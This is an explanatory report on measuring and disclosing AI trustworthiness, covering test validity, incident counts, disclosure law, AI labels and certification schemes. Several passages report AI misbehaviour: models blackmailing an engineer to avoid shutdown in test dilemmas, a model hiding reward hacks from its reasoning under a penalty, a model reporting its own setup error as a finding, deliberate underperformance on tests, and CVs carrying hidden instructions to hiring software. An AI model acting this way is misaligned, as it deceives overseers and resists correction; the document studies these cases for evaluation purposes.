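| Valid and reliable | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, quality | Share of highly ranked recruits who do the job well a year later |
| Safe | Safety | Serious harms to applicants per million applications |
| Secure and resilient | Security, resilience, integrity, availability | Share of CVs with hidden instructions to the software that gain a higher rank |
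| Accountable and transparent | Accountability, transparency | Share of rejected applicants who can get a mistake corrected |
| Explainable and interpretable | Transparency | How often the stated reasons match the factors that changed the ranking |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy | Amount of personal data the vendor keeps after the vacancy closes |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | None | Gap in shortlisting rates between equally qualified men and women |

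The NIST and ISO lists mostly agree. ISO adds authenticity, controllability and usability. Only NIST includes fairness, perhaps because the ISO vocabulary also has to apply to products that make no decisions about people.

Neither list specifies how much of each property is enough, or what to do when two conflict. If the vendor promptly deletes applicants' data, their privacy is protected, but nobody can check a year later whether the rankings were right. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review by Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025; final version 2026), also notes that there is no agreed way to convert accuracy, privacy and fairness into a common unit. Anyone who publishes a single trustworthiness score has therefore decided how much privacy is worth a point of accuracy, and buyers may disagree. Reporting each property separately avoids making that choice for them.

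Researchers have studied some properties of trustworthy AI more than others. Mehrotra and colleagues searched the proceedings of AIES and FAccT, two major conferences on AI ethics, and found 43 papers that defined, measured or modelled trustworthiness. Transparency came up in 21 of them and accountability in 12, but safety and reliability in only three each. One possible reason is that checking whether a company has published a document is easier than checking whether its product is safe.

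After choosing the indicators, an evaluator should use test cases that resemble those the system will handle in use and that the developer has not trained it on. The evaluator also needs enough cases. If the system's true rate of serious failure is *p*, the chance of seeing no serious failure in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5 per cent only when *p* is more than about 3 ÷ *n*. So 3,000 cases without a serious failure show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the system fails seriously less than about once in 1,000 uses. For software that ranks 10 million applications a year, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 10,000 serious failures a year.

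### Whether a test measures the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. Suppose a vendor measures how well its software picks good employees by counting how many recruits are still in the job after a year. Software that favours people who live near the office might do well on this test, because a short commute is a reason to stay, even if it passes over more capable applicants who live further away. The vendor could repeat the test every year and get the same result, so consistent results don't show that the test is valid.

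A valid score should agree with other measures of the same property, such as supervisors' ratings or samples of the recruits' work. It should not change when something irrelevant does, such as the layout of a CV. Most importantly, it should predict what happens when the system is used. These checks take time, and evaluators often lack the information to make them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviews the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that developers use to compare their models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise one round of these reviews in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others.

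A more basic mistake is to measure trust and call the result trustworthiness. Mehrotra and colleagues found a "problematic conflation" of the two in the conference papers. Seven of the 43 papers used people's reliance on the AI as a measure, mostly by recording how often participants gave the same answer as the AI. Three used rating scales, one of them the trust questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. If a vendor gave its software a friendlier voice and changed nothing else, both reliance and ratings might go up. A policymaker who took them for measures of trustworthiness would conclude that the software had become more trustworthy.

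Mehrotra and colleagues do not count how many papers make this mistake, and some of the researchers may have set out to study perceptions. Perceived trustworthiness is reasonable to study, provided nobody presents it as evidence about the system. One of the papers, by Schoeffer and colleagues, was meant to help people judge whether automated loan decisions are fair. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that participants in a controlled study may be content with an explanation that would be of little use to someone who has just been refused a loan.

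The review also covers whether researchers checked their measurements, either by verification (confirming with objective evidence that a system has the stated properties) or by validation (confirming this under real conditions of use). Of the 43 papers, 34 did neither explicitly. Five of the other nine relied on surveys, and none of the nine tested a system across varied real-world settings. The count of 34 probably makes the field look worse than it is, since about a third of the papers are normative and may have had no measurements to check. Still, little published work shows that a trustworthiness score predicts how a system behaves once people depend on it.

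### When a score improves and the system does not

Developers use many indicators as targets, which can weaken the link between an indicator and the property it is meant to measure. Three cases from 2026 show how a good score can mislead, even when capable, well-funded teams measure it.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, including one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour away. The researchers first wrote thousands of dilemmas much like those in the test and trained a model on examples of an AI behaving well in them. This cut the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also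 included good ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1 per cent with more of these examples.

In controlled experiments, training on dilemmas like those in the test almost eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, partly in this way, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

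In the same research, Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations were quite unlike the test, in which the AI itself has to act. The model did as well on the test as one trained on about 28 times as much test-like material, and it did better on a separate assessment of its behaviour. The two models thus differed in the property the test was supposed to measure, but only the separate assessment showed the difference. Evaluators should therefore keep some tests from developers, which raises the question of who runs those tests and what access they have.

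Many AI models work through a problem in text before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released product, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. According to the passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent over the run. Anyone counting those words would have thought the model was learning not to take shortcuts.

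Features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so reading its reasoning was still of some use. But the reasoning had become a worse indicator of hacking, and counting suspicious words did not reveal this.

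In the third case, two models with similar benchmark results differed at real work, although no training had gone wrong. The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. Epoch AI also gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and grades the results against the standard it sets for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent of that standard on average. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher, although the two models roughly tie on the index. None of the six models in the study met the full standard.

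The index sometimes matches performance at work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had tested earlier versions of the two models a few weeks before, and both scored 65 per cent. Their index scores were also close, at 166 and 164, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The two models were therefore nearly tied on the index both times, but they performed equally at work in October and unequally in November. A buyer who saw only the index could not have known which to expect. Lee also found that the model with the higher overall score was weaker at software engineering, so even a sound average can lead a buyer to the wrong product.

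According to Hong and colleagues, there is a gap between benchmarks and real work because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models to do well on them, and real work also calls for judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low for them to finish, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A benchmark of short questions would be unlikely to expose this kind of mistake.

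The October round of Epoch's test had only 11 tasks, so one or two of them could have moved the averages substantially, and all of them came from a single research institute. A firm that hires warehouse staff would learn more by trying the software on 200 of its own past vacancies.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Google examined this possibility for Gemini 4 Argon under the heading "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

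### Following a system in use

Testing cannot reveal every fault, because some appear only when many people use a system for purposes its developers did not foresee. Regulators and researchers therefore collect reports of incidents in which a system caused or nearly caused harm.

The AI Incident Database is a voluntary public archive that takes submissions from anyone and relies heavily on news stories. Its editors record what happened, who is said to have developed and deployed the system, and who was harmed. Such an archive is useful for learning what can go wrong but is a poor guide to how often it does, because journalists write about a chatbot that insults a celebrity but seldom hear of a clerk whom software wrongly rejected, and the clerk may not know about the error either.

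Other reports are compulsory. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by hiring software could qualify, but the vendor can report it only after noticing it. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. Since 2021, companies in the United States have had to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving. The federal road safety regulator, which collects these reports, warns that they omit the number of vehicles and the miles driven, so they are not enough to compare the safety of different companies' cars.

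The same problem affects any count of AI incidents. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone reports

Only the middle term is a property of the system. In an invented example, reports about a hiring tool double in a year when it processes four times as many applications.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications ranked | 10 million | 40 million |
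| Incident reports | 200 | 400 |
| Reports per million applications | 20 | 10 |
| True incidents per million, if people report 5 per cent of incidents in both years | 400 | 200 |
| True incidents per million, if the share reported rises from 5 to 10 per cent | 400 | 100 |
| True incidents per million, if the share reported falls from 5 to 1 per cent | 400 | 1,000 |

Complaints about the tool have doubled to 400, but applications have quadrupled, so reports per application have halved. If people are as likely to report an incident as before, the tool has become twice as safe to use. If a new law has made reporting more common, the improvement is larger still. But if applicants have grown used to bad decisions and are only a fifth as likely to report them, the tool has become two and a half times as harmful per application. Dividing reports by applications corrects for growth in use, but not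 for changes in how likely people are to report an incident.

Regulators can partly address this by requiring companies that report incidents to also report how much people use the system for each task. The breakdown matters because if a tool spreads from clerical jobs to engineering jobs, where it makes more mistakes, its overall incident rate will rise even if it gets no worse at either.

An evaluator can check a random sample of decisions instead of relying on complaints. If 60 out of 2,000 are wrong, the error rate is about 3 per cent, and probably between 2.3 and 3.8 per cent. Sampling works well for ordinary errors, as long as someone can tell which decisions were wrong, but badly for rare and serious harm. If there were 100 incidents per million applications, a sample of 2,000 would most likely contain none, and a regulator would have to rely on reports to learn of them.

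## Disclosure of system quality and of AI use

A test of hiring software helps a personnel manager only if she learns the result. Disclosure rules, which lawmakers usually call transparency rules, are supposed to ensure that she does. But people use the word "transparency" both for telling people how good a system is, for example by publishing its error rate, and for telling them that someone used AI, for example by labelling a news article. An error rate helps a buyer choose between two products. An "AI-generated" label can appear on good or bad work, so it helps only readers who know how AI work compares with the alternative.

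### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was the used-car market, where bad cars are called "lemons" in American slang.

The same thing could happen with hiring software. Suppose half the products are good and worth £10,000 a year to an employer, and the other half are bad and worth £2,000. Good software costs its vendor £7,000 a year to supply, and bad software costs £1,000. An employer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, £6,000. Vendors of good software lose money at that price, so they leave. Once employers realise that only bad products remain, they will pay no more than £2,000. Selling good software for £8,500 would benefit both vendor and employer, but the sale never takes place. Employers' expectations are correct on average at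 every stage, but they lack what Lee and See call resolution, because they don't distinguish good products from bad ones.

A vendor with a good product can publish evidence of its quality. In theory, no law is needed to make vendors do this, provided that buyers can verify the evidence and publishing it costs nothing. The best vendor publishes first. Buyers then think less of every vendor that hasn't published, so the second best does too, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) points out that it often stops partway. Sellers publish favourable information and delay or hide the rest, or they describe a product in such complicated terms that buyers give up. Makers of healthy food tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy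 food often don't. Compulsory nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades have changed what people buy.

Selective disclosure is especially easy with AI because vendors can choose from so many benchmarks. Suppose a hiring tool is right 70 per cent of the time, and individual test results vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A vendor who runs ten tests and publishes only the best result will report about 78 per cent on average. A law that specified the test in advance would prevent this, but a law against false statements would not, because the published result is genuine.

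### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues built a small artificial market to find out how much disclosure helps buyers. They recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, and participants found out immediately whether the answer was right.

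Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. The researchers replaced all ten after every decision, so nobody could find one good system and keep using it.

The groups also differed in what they could see. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw a badge with each system's accuracy in a test. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, to represent products that do well on a benchmark and fail elsewhere. With full disclosure, participants also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which was enough to identify the good ones with certainty. The researchers tried full disclosure with only one group, of 30 people, for whom nine of the ten systems were bad. The other six groups had 50 people each.

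The market with six bad systems shows how valuable an incomplete signal can be. Participants could earn 27 coins per decision on average from a good system (90 per cent of 30) and 4.5 from a bad one (15 per cent of 30). From earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right 55 per cent of the time without help, which would earn them 16.5 coins. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system with a high score is good equals the share of systems that are good and have a high score, divided by the share of all systems that have one:

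0.4 × 1 ÷ (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ⅓) = 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = ⅔

| Six of the ten systems are bad | No disclosure | Accuracy badge |
|---|---|---|
| Systems worth considering | All 10 | The 6 with a high score |
| Good systems among them | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that the chosen system is good | 40 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Expected coins from handing over a decision | (0.4 × 27) + (0.6 × 4.5) = 13.5 | (⅔ × 27) + (⅓ × 4.5) = 19.5 |
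| Expected gain over deciding alone | −3 | +3 |

The badge identifies four of the six bad systems. Participants still cannot identify the other two, but handing over a decision is now worthwhile, which it was not before.

The badges helped people choose between systems. In this market, they cut by about 60 per cent the odds that a delegated decision went to a bad system. Participants who saw badges earned about 24 more coins per ten decisions than those who didn't, equivalent to 0.8 of an extra correct answer. The gain was about 36 coins when only three systems were bad and 8 coins when nine were, though the smaller gain could easily have been chance. In the market with nine bad systems, only one of the four systems with a high score was good, so even someone who always followed the badges would usually have picked a bad system.

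The badges made no clear difference to how often people used AI. In the market with six bad systems, participants with and without badges handed over decisions at similar rates, although the researchers calculated that those with badges should have used AI and those without should have decided alone. Without any disclosure, people used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad, and they learned little over 30 rounds of feedback. Partial disclosure moved decisions from worse systems to better ones, but it didn't help people choose between a system and their own judgement.

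Full disclosure didn't solve that problem either. Participants could see which system was 90 per cent accurate, but they handed over only about 58 per cent of their decisions. That cost them 147 coins on average, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected to earn by handing over every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but did not test these. With ten cents at stake, some people may have preferred to do the task themselves.

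Erlei and colleagues conclude that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than exhaustive ones. Their experiment supports simple rules but isn't evidence against fuller ones. In the market with nine bad systems, people with full disclosure earned about 91 more coins per ten decisions than people with none, whereas the badge alone added only 8. Full disclosure meant adding just one more label that was easy to read, so the experiment didn't test whether buyers can cope with a 200-page document.

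Conditions in the artificial market were also more favourable to disclosure than they would be in a real one. Every system had to show its badge, every badge was true, and the researchers told participants how often a bad system would have a high score. Sellers and prices never changed, so the study can't show whether disclosure keeps good vendors in business, which was Akerlof's concern. A system that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 15 per cent of the time is also far worse than a coin toss. Real products are probably closer in quality, so choosing the wrong one does less harm but is harder to notice.

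### What developers must publish

Legislators have so far imposed most disclosure duties on developers of large general-purpose models, not on vendors of products such as hiring software. The main duties as of early December 2026 are as follows.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Providers of general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
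| **What they must publish** | A summary of the content used for training | A report on each new model; those with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework | A report on each model; those with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework |
| **What they give only to authorities or business customers** | Technical documentation | Reports of critical safety incidents | Reports of critical safety incidents |
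| **Status** | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's rules require AI providers to make little information public. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all providers must document their models for the authorities or for firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The summary is useful to an author who wants to know whether a developer used their books, but it is not much help in finding out how often the model is wrong. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter.

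California and New York require developers to publish more about safety, but mainly about catastrophes. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York's law covers risks such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A safety framework is the developer's own account of how it assesses and limits such risks. Incident reports under the New York law are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders won't be able to compare them with what developers have published. The exemption has some justification, since a report might describe a weakness that someone else could exploit. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes that a law in Illinois will also start in 2027.

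These publications may matter a great deal to public safety, but they would tell a personnel manager almost nothing about the software she uses. Developers also have wide freedom in choosing how to assess their models, so they could still run ten tests and publish only the best result.

Another part of the AI Act, much closer to the accuracy badge, requires vendors of high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, to give customers instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits. This rule was due to apply from August 2026, but according to WSGR Data Advisor the EU has postponed the main requirements for such systems until 2 December 2027.

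The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for how much they publish about matters such as training data, computing power, testing and use. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

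The researchers changed some of the questions and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the drop from 58 to 40 doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. The scores also date from before California's law and the EU's enforcement powers took effect. The index measures only openness, so a high score doesn't show that a model is good.

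The leading developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle. If unravelling worked well, they should have scored near the top, because the companies with the strongest models would disclose the most. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one. That seems plausible, since customers can try a chatbot before they pay for it, and few are likely to choose one based on how well its developer documents it.

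### Labels on AI-generated content

Rules about disclosing AI use are spreading faster. Since 2 August 2026, providers in the EU have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, meaning a realistic image, video or recording that AI has generated or altered, has to say so. So does anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Providers must also mark AI output in a way that software can detect, though those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026. China has required both visible labels and hidden marks since September 2025.

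The Commission says the EU's measures are meant to reduce deception and help people make informed choices. Whether a visible label helps readers make informed choices depends on what they conclude from it.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested this on 3,861 people in Britain in mid-2024. Earlier experiments had given mixed results, perhaps because most used online volunteers. Wang and colleagues drew a random sample from postal addresses, so their result is a better guide to the whole population. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

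The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4 per cent of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced readers' interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on their support for it or on their concern about misinformation in general.

Half the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in journalism. Going by the figures, the label lowered the article's score by roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and by only 0.08 among those who had. Unfamiliarity may therefore account for much of the effect, in which case the effect will have shrunk since 2024. But the researchers had expected the explanation to make the label more damaging, and they tested many combinations, so the result needs to be replicated.

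### When lower trust is a success

The experiment can't show whether the fall in perceived accuracy is a failure of the policy or welcome caution by readers, because everyone in each version read the same text, with or without the label. The answer depends on whether labelled articles outside the experiment are less accurate than unlabelled ones.

Suppose that 90 per cent of labelled articles are accurate, and the same share of unlabelled ones. A reader who doubts a labelled article will be wrong nine times in ten, the same as if she had picked an article at random. The label has lowered her trust without helping her judge which articles are accurate. Now suppose that only 60 per cent of labelled articles are accurate, against 90 per cent of unlabelled ones. Her doubt is then four times as likely to be justified for a labelled article as for an unlabelled one. In this case the label helps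 her tell accurate articles from inaccurate ones, and a regulator should want her to trust labelled articles less.

The size of the fall matters too, since readers can doubt poor articles too little or decent ones too much. A label that sensibly made people cautious about ChatGPT in 2024 may mislead them about a better model, and if AI articles became more accurate than human ones, it would lead readers to trust the more accurate articles less. A label could still be justified because people want to know who or what wrote something, but that is a different aim from helping them judge its accuracy.

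The case for labels is stronger for pictures of news events, because a photograph is evidence that something happened and a generated image is not. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, mostly political, and asked whether the events in them had happened. Six posts contained genuine photographs, and six contained images that AI had generated or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

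Each label lowered belief in the AI images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The equal effect suggests that people treated either label as a general warning and paid little attention to its wording. This is a drawback for someone who uses AI to make an honest illustration, because a label could make people believe it less too.

Pawelczyk and colleagues mainly wanted to know how labelling some images affects belief in the unlabelled ones. If people expect AI images to have labels, they may take the absence of one as a sign that a picture is real. Belief in unlabelled images rose by about 0.02, or a fifth of the direct effect. Most of this rise seems to have been harmless or even useful, because belief in genuine photographs rose by 0.024, while belief in unlabelled AI images rose by only 0.011, which could have been due to chance. However, the study was too small to establish that these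 two increases differ.

These figures give a rough idea of how many AI images a platform has to label. Suppose it labels a share *k* of them, and that each effect stays the same size whatever *k* is. Taking the less favourable figure of 0.019 for the rise in belief in unlabelled images, average belief in AI images changes by

−0.091*k* + 0.019(1 − *k*)

which is negative as long as *k* is more than about 17 per cent. Labelling even a fifth of AI images would thus make people slightly less credulous on average. But the average conceals who escapes. A charity that illustrates a leaflet with AI will probably comply, and a propagandist will not, so the images that gain credibility may be the ones made to deceive. The spillover could also grow as coverage improves, because the absence of a label becomes better evidence that a picture is genuine. A platform that labels 95 per cent of AI images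 may leave its users more exposed to the remaining 5 per cent.

Labels may affect people's actions differently from their beliefs. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian website that sells cars at an average price of about $62,000. Some users saw a summary of the strengths and weaknesses described in other customers' reviews. When the summary was labelled "AI-generated", about 3.0 per cent of visits led to an appointment with a dealer, compared with 2.5 per cent when it had no label. But purchases fell from about 0.10 to 0.05 per cent.

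According to the researchers, people assumed the AI had worked through a great many reviews, so they took both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously. The strengths persuaded them to visit a dealer, but the weaknesses put them off when they had to pay. The label seems to have made the text more credible here, which is the opposite of the usual finding. The estimate for purchases rests on small numbers, 38 with the label and 70 without, so its size is uncertain.

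Choi and colleagues present the lost sales as an economic cost of disclosure. The lost sales certainly cost the website money, but it is unclear whether they harmed customers, because a buyer who rejects a car over its high maintenance costs may have avoided a bad purchase. Nobody recorded whether those who bought were satisfied with their cars.

A better sign that a label works would be that people check what they read. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), 40 participants read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure of AI use, or a detailed one that described each step, confirmed that a human editor had overseen the work and gave a contact for reporting errors. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, but both disclosures led people to check sources more. The result is preliminary because the study was small.

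### People who admit using AI

Disclosing AI use can also lower trust in whoever discloses it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people judged professors, managers, investment funds and others that had used AI for their work. Participants trusted those that disclosed it less than those that didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18 per cent when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who disclosed it fell by 20 per cent.

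Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell less, but still fell, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, examines why disclosing AI use lowers trust. In one example, a human resources manager reveals that she used ChatGPT to shortlist candidates. Her colleagues may think that this is not how people normally do the job (typicality), that she isn't putting in the effort (commitment), and that the shortlist doesn't reflect her own judgement (authenticity). In an experiment with written scenarios, disclosure lowered all three perceptions in turn, and with them trust.

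These concerns are not directly about the quality of the shortlist. The first should fade as AI becomes ordinary in office work, and Reimann expects that the loss of trust from disclosure may shrink over time. The other two are harder to dismiss. If a professor lets software grade essays and never reads them, students have a reason to trust the professor less even if the grades are fair, because they also rely on the professor to notice when someone is struggling. As with labels on articles, the penalty is justified only to the extent that people who use AI do worse or less careful work.

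The trust penalty for disclosing AI use also gives people a reason to hide it. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when a third party exposes someone's AI use, which ought to encourage honesty, but only if people are likely enough to be caught. Suppose exposure reduces trust one and a half times as much as disclosure does. Someone who cares only about being trusted will then do better to hide their AI use unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. Detection is rarely that reliable, so a disclosure rule that nobody enforces will mostly penalise people who obey it. Honest people then have a reason to stop disclosing, much as honest sellers leave a market for lemons when they can't prove the quality of their goods.

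Enforcing disclosure would remove the advantage of hiding AI use, but people who use AI well would still be penalized for it. The penalty was smaller among people who thought AI was accurate, which suggests disclosing the system's quality along with its use. For example, a manager might tell her colleagues that she had used software for the shortlist, and that it had agreed with an independent panel in 180 of the firm's last 200 cases. They could then judge the shortlist by the software's record.

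## Certification labels

A vendor can publish its software's record, but a busy personnel manager may not read it and usually cannot check it. A certification label could solve both problems, because an outside body has done the checking and she only has to look for its mark. People seem to use labels this way. In Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, which the UK government published, most participants were satisfied to know that a product had a certificate, without further information. But this also means that few will notice if the checking was poor or covered something they don't care about.

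### From criteria to the manager's conclusion

Certification starts with criteria, which for hiring software might include that equally qualified men and women reach the shortlist at rates no more than three percentage points apart. An assessor then looks for evidence that the product meets the criteria by reading the vendor's documents, interviewing its staff or testing the software. How far anyone should rely on the findings depends on the assessor's access and independence. If the evidence is good enough, the issuer awards a certificate, which normally specifies what it covers and when it expires. The vendor puts the label on its website, often without those details, and a manager sees it and draws a conclusion about the software. The issuer should check again later and withdraw the certificate if the product no longer qualifies.

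The issuer has the least control over what the manager concludes from the label. If the assessor looked only at how the vendor stores applicants' data, the certificate may be accurate, but the manager would be wrong to take the label as a sign that the software ranks people well. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. They found that labels could ease concerns about privacy and data protection, but that concerns about a model's performance were harder to address. The participants were right to be cautious, because the best-known AI certificate doesn't cover performance.

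### What existing schemes certify

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard published in 2023 for organisations that develop or use AI. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, its risk assessments and who is responsible for what. ISO writes the standard, but separate certification bodies award the certificates. They read the organisation's documents and then check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Anthropic have all obtained one.

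SimeonOnSecurity, a security blog, compares ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO 27001, its counterpart for information security. Attackers still break into organisations certified to ISO 27001, because the certificate confirms that a firm has a process and reviews it, not that its systems can resist an attack. Similarly, a vendor could record that its hiring software gets 40 per cent of applicants wrong, discuss this at a review, accept the risk and, in principle, keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

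One advantage of certifying the process is that a good process also covers the next version of a product, whereas a product certificate may be out of date as soon as the vendor changes the model. A firm that has to record errors and put someone in charge of fixing them may well produce better software, but a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether it has. According to the Responsible AI Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*, an expert working group has called for tools for certifying more than management systems. Several schemes already assess products or services, as the table shows.

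| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What a buyer of hiring software could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's policies, risk assessments and records | The vendor has a working process for managing AI |
| CertifAIEd, from the engineering association IEEE | A product, against criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and bias | The product met those ethical criteria |
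| AIUC-1, for AI agents | The vendor's safeguards, with technical tests at least every quarter | The agent coped with certain attacks and errors in recent tests |
| Digital Trust Label, which the Swiss Digital Initiative launched in 2022 | The security, data protection, reliability and fairness to users of any digital service | The service treats data and users properly |
| CE marking under the EU AI Act | A high-risk system's compliance with the Act | The vendor has declared that the software meets the legal requirements |

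Once the postponed rules apply to recruitment software, providers will normally assess their own software for the CE mark. No third party has to agree, even though the mark may look like a certification label.

None of these schemes certifies that hiring software picks good employees. An assessor would have to follow recruits for a year or so to check this, and by then the vendor might have replaced the model.

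### Labels on fictional products

Three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label makes people trust an AI system more. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to decide whom to interview. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI, with an explanation of what it meant. In the second experiment, one version of the label also listed the seven requirements in the European guidelines for trustworthy AI. The third experiment used only this fuller label and added systems for university admissions and recommending music and television series.

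Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how competent they thought the system was (cognitive trust) and how honest and well-meaning they thought it was (affective trust). The table shows how much higher trust was with a label than without one.

| Experiment | System | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (128 people) | MyJob | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 |
| Second (232 people) | MyJob | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 |
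| Second | MyJob | With requirements | +2.63 | +1.97 |
| Third (846 people) | Music recommender | With requirements | +0.77 | +0.99 |
| Third | MyJob | With requirements | +0.81 | +0.87 |

Labels raised trust in every experiment, but by very different amounts. The simple label had about twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although the system was the same. The researchers recruited participants for both through social media and direct messages, whereas the third experiment used a sample that resembled the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Its smaller effects are therefore probably the best guide. However, participants in that experiment who saw no label were told that the system "has not received a certification label", so the effects may combine a gain from having the label with a loss from being told that it was missing.

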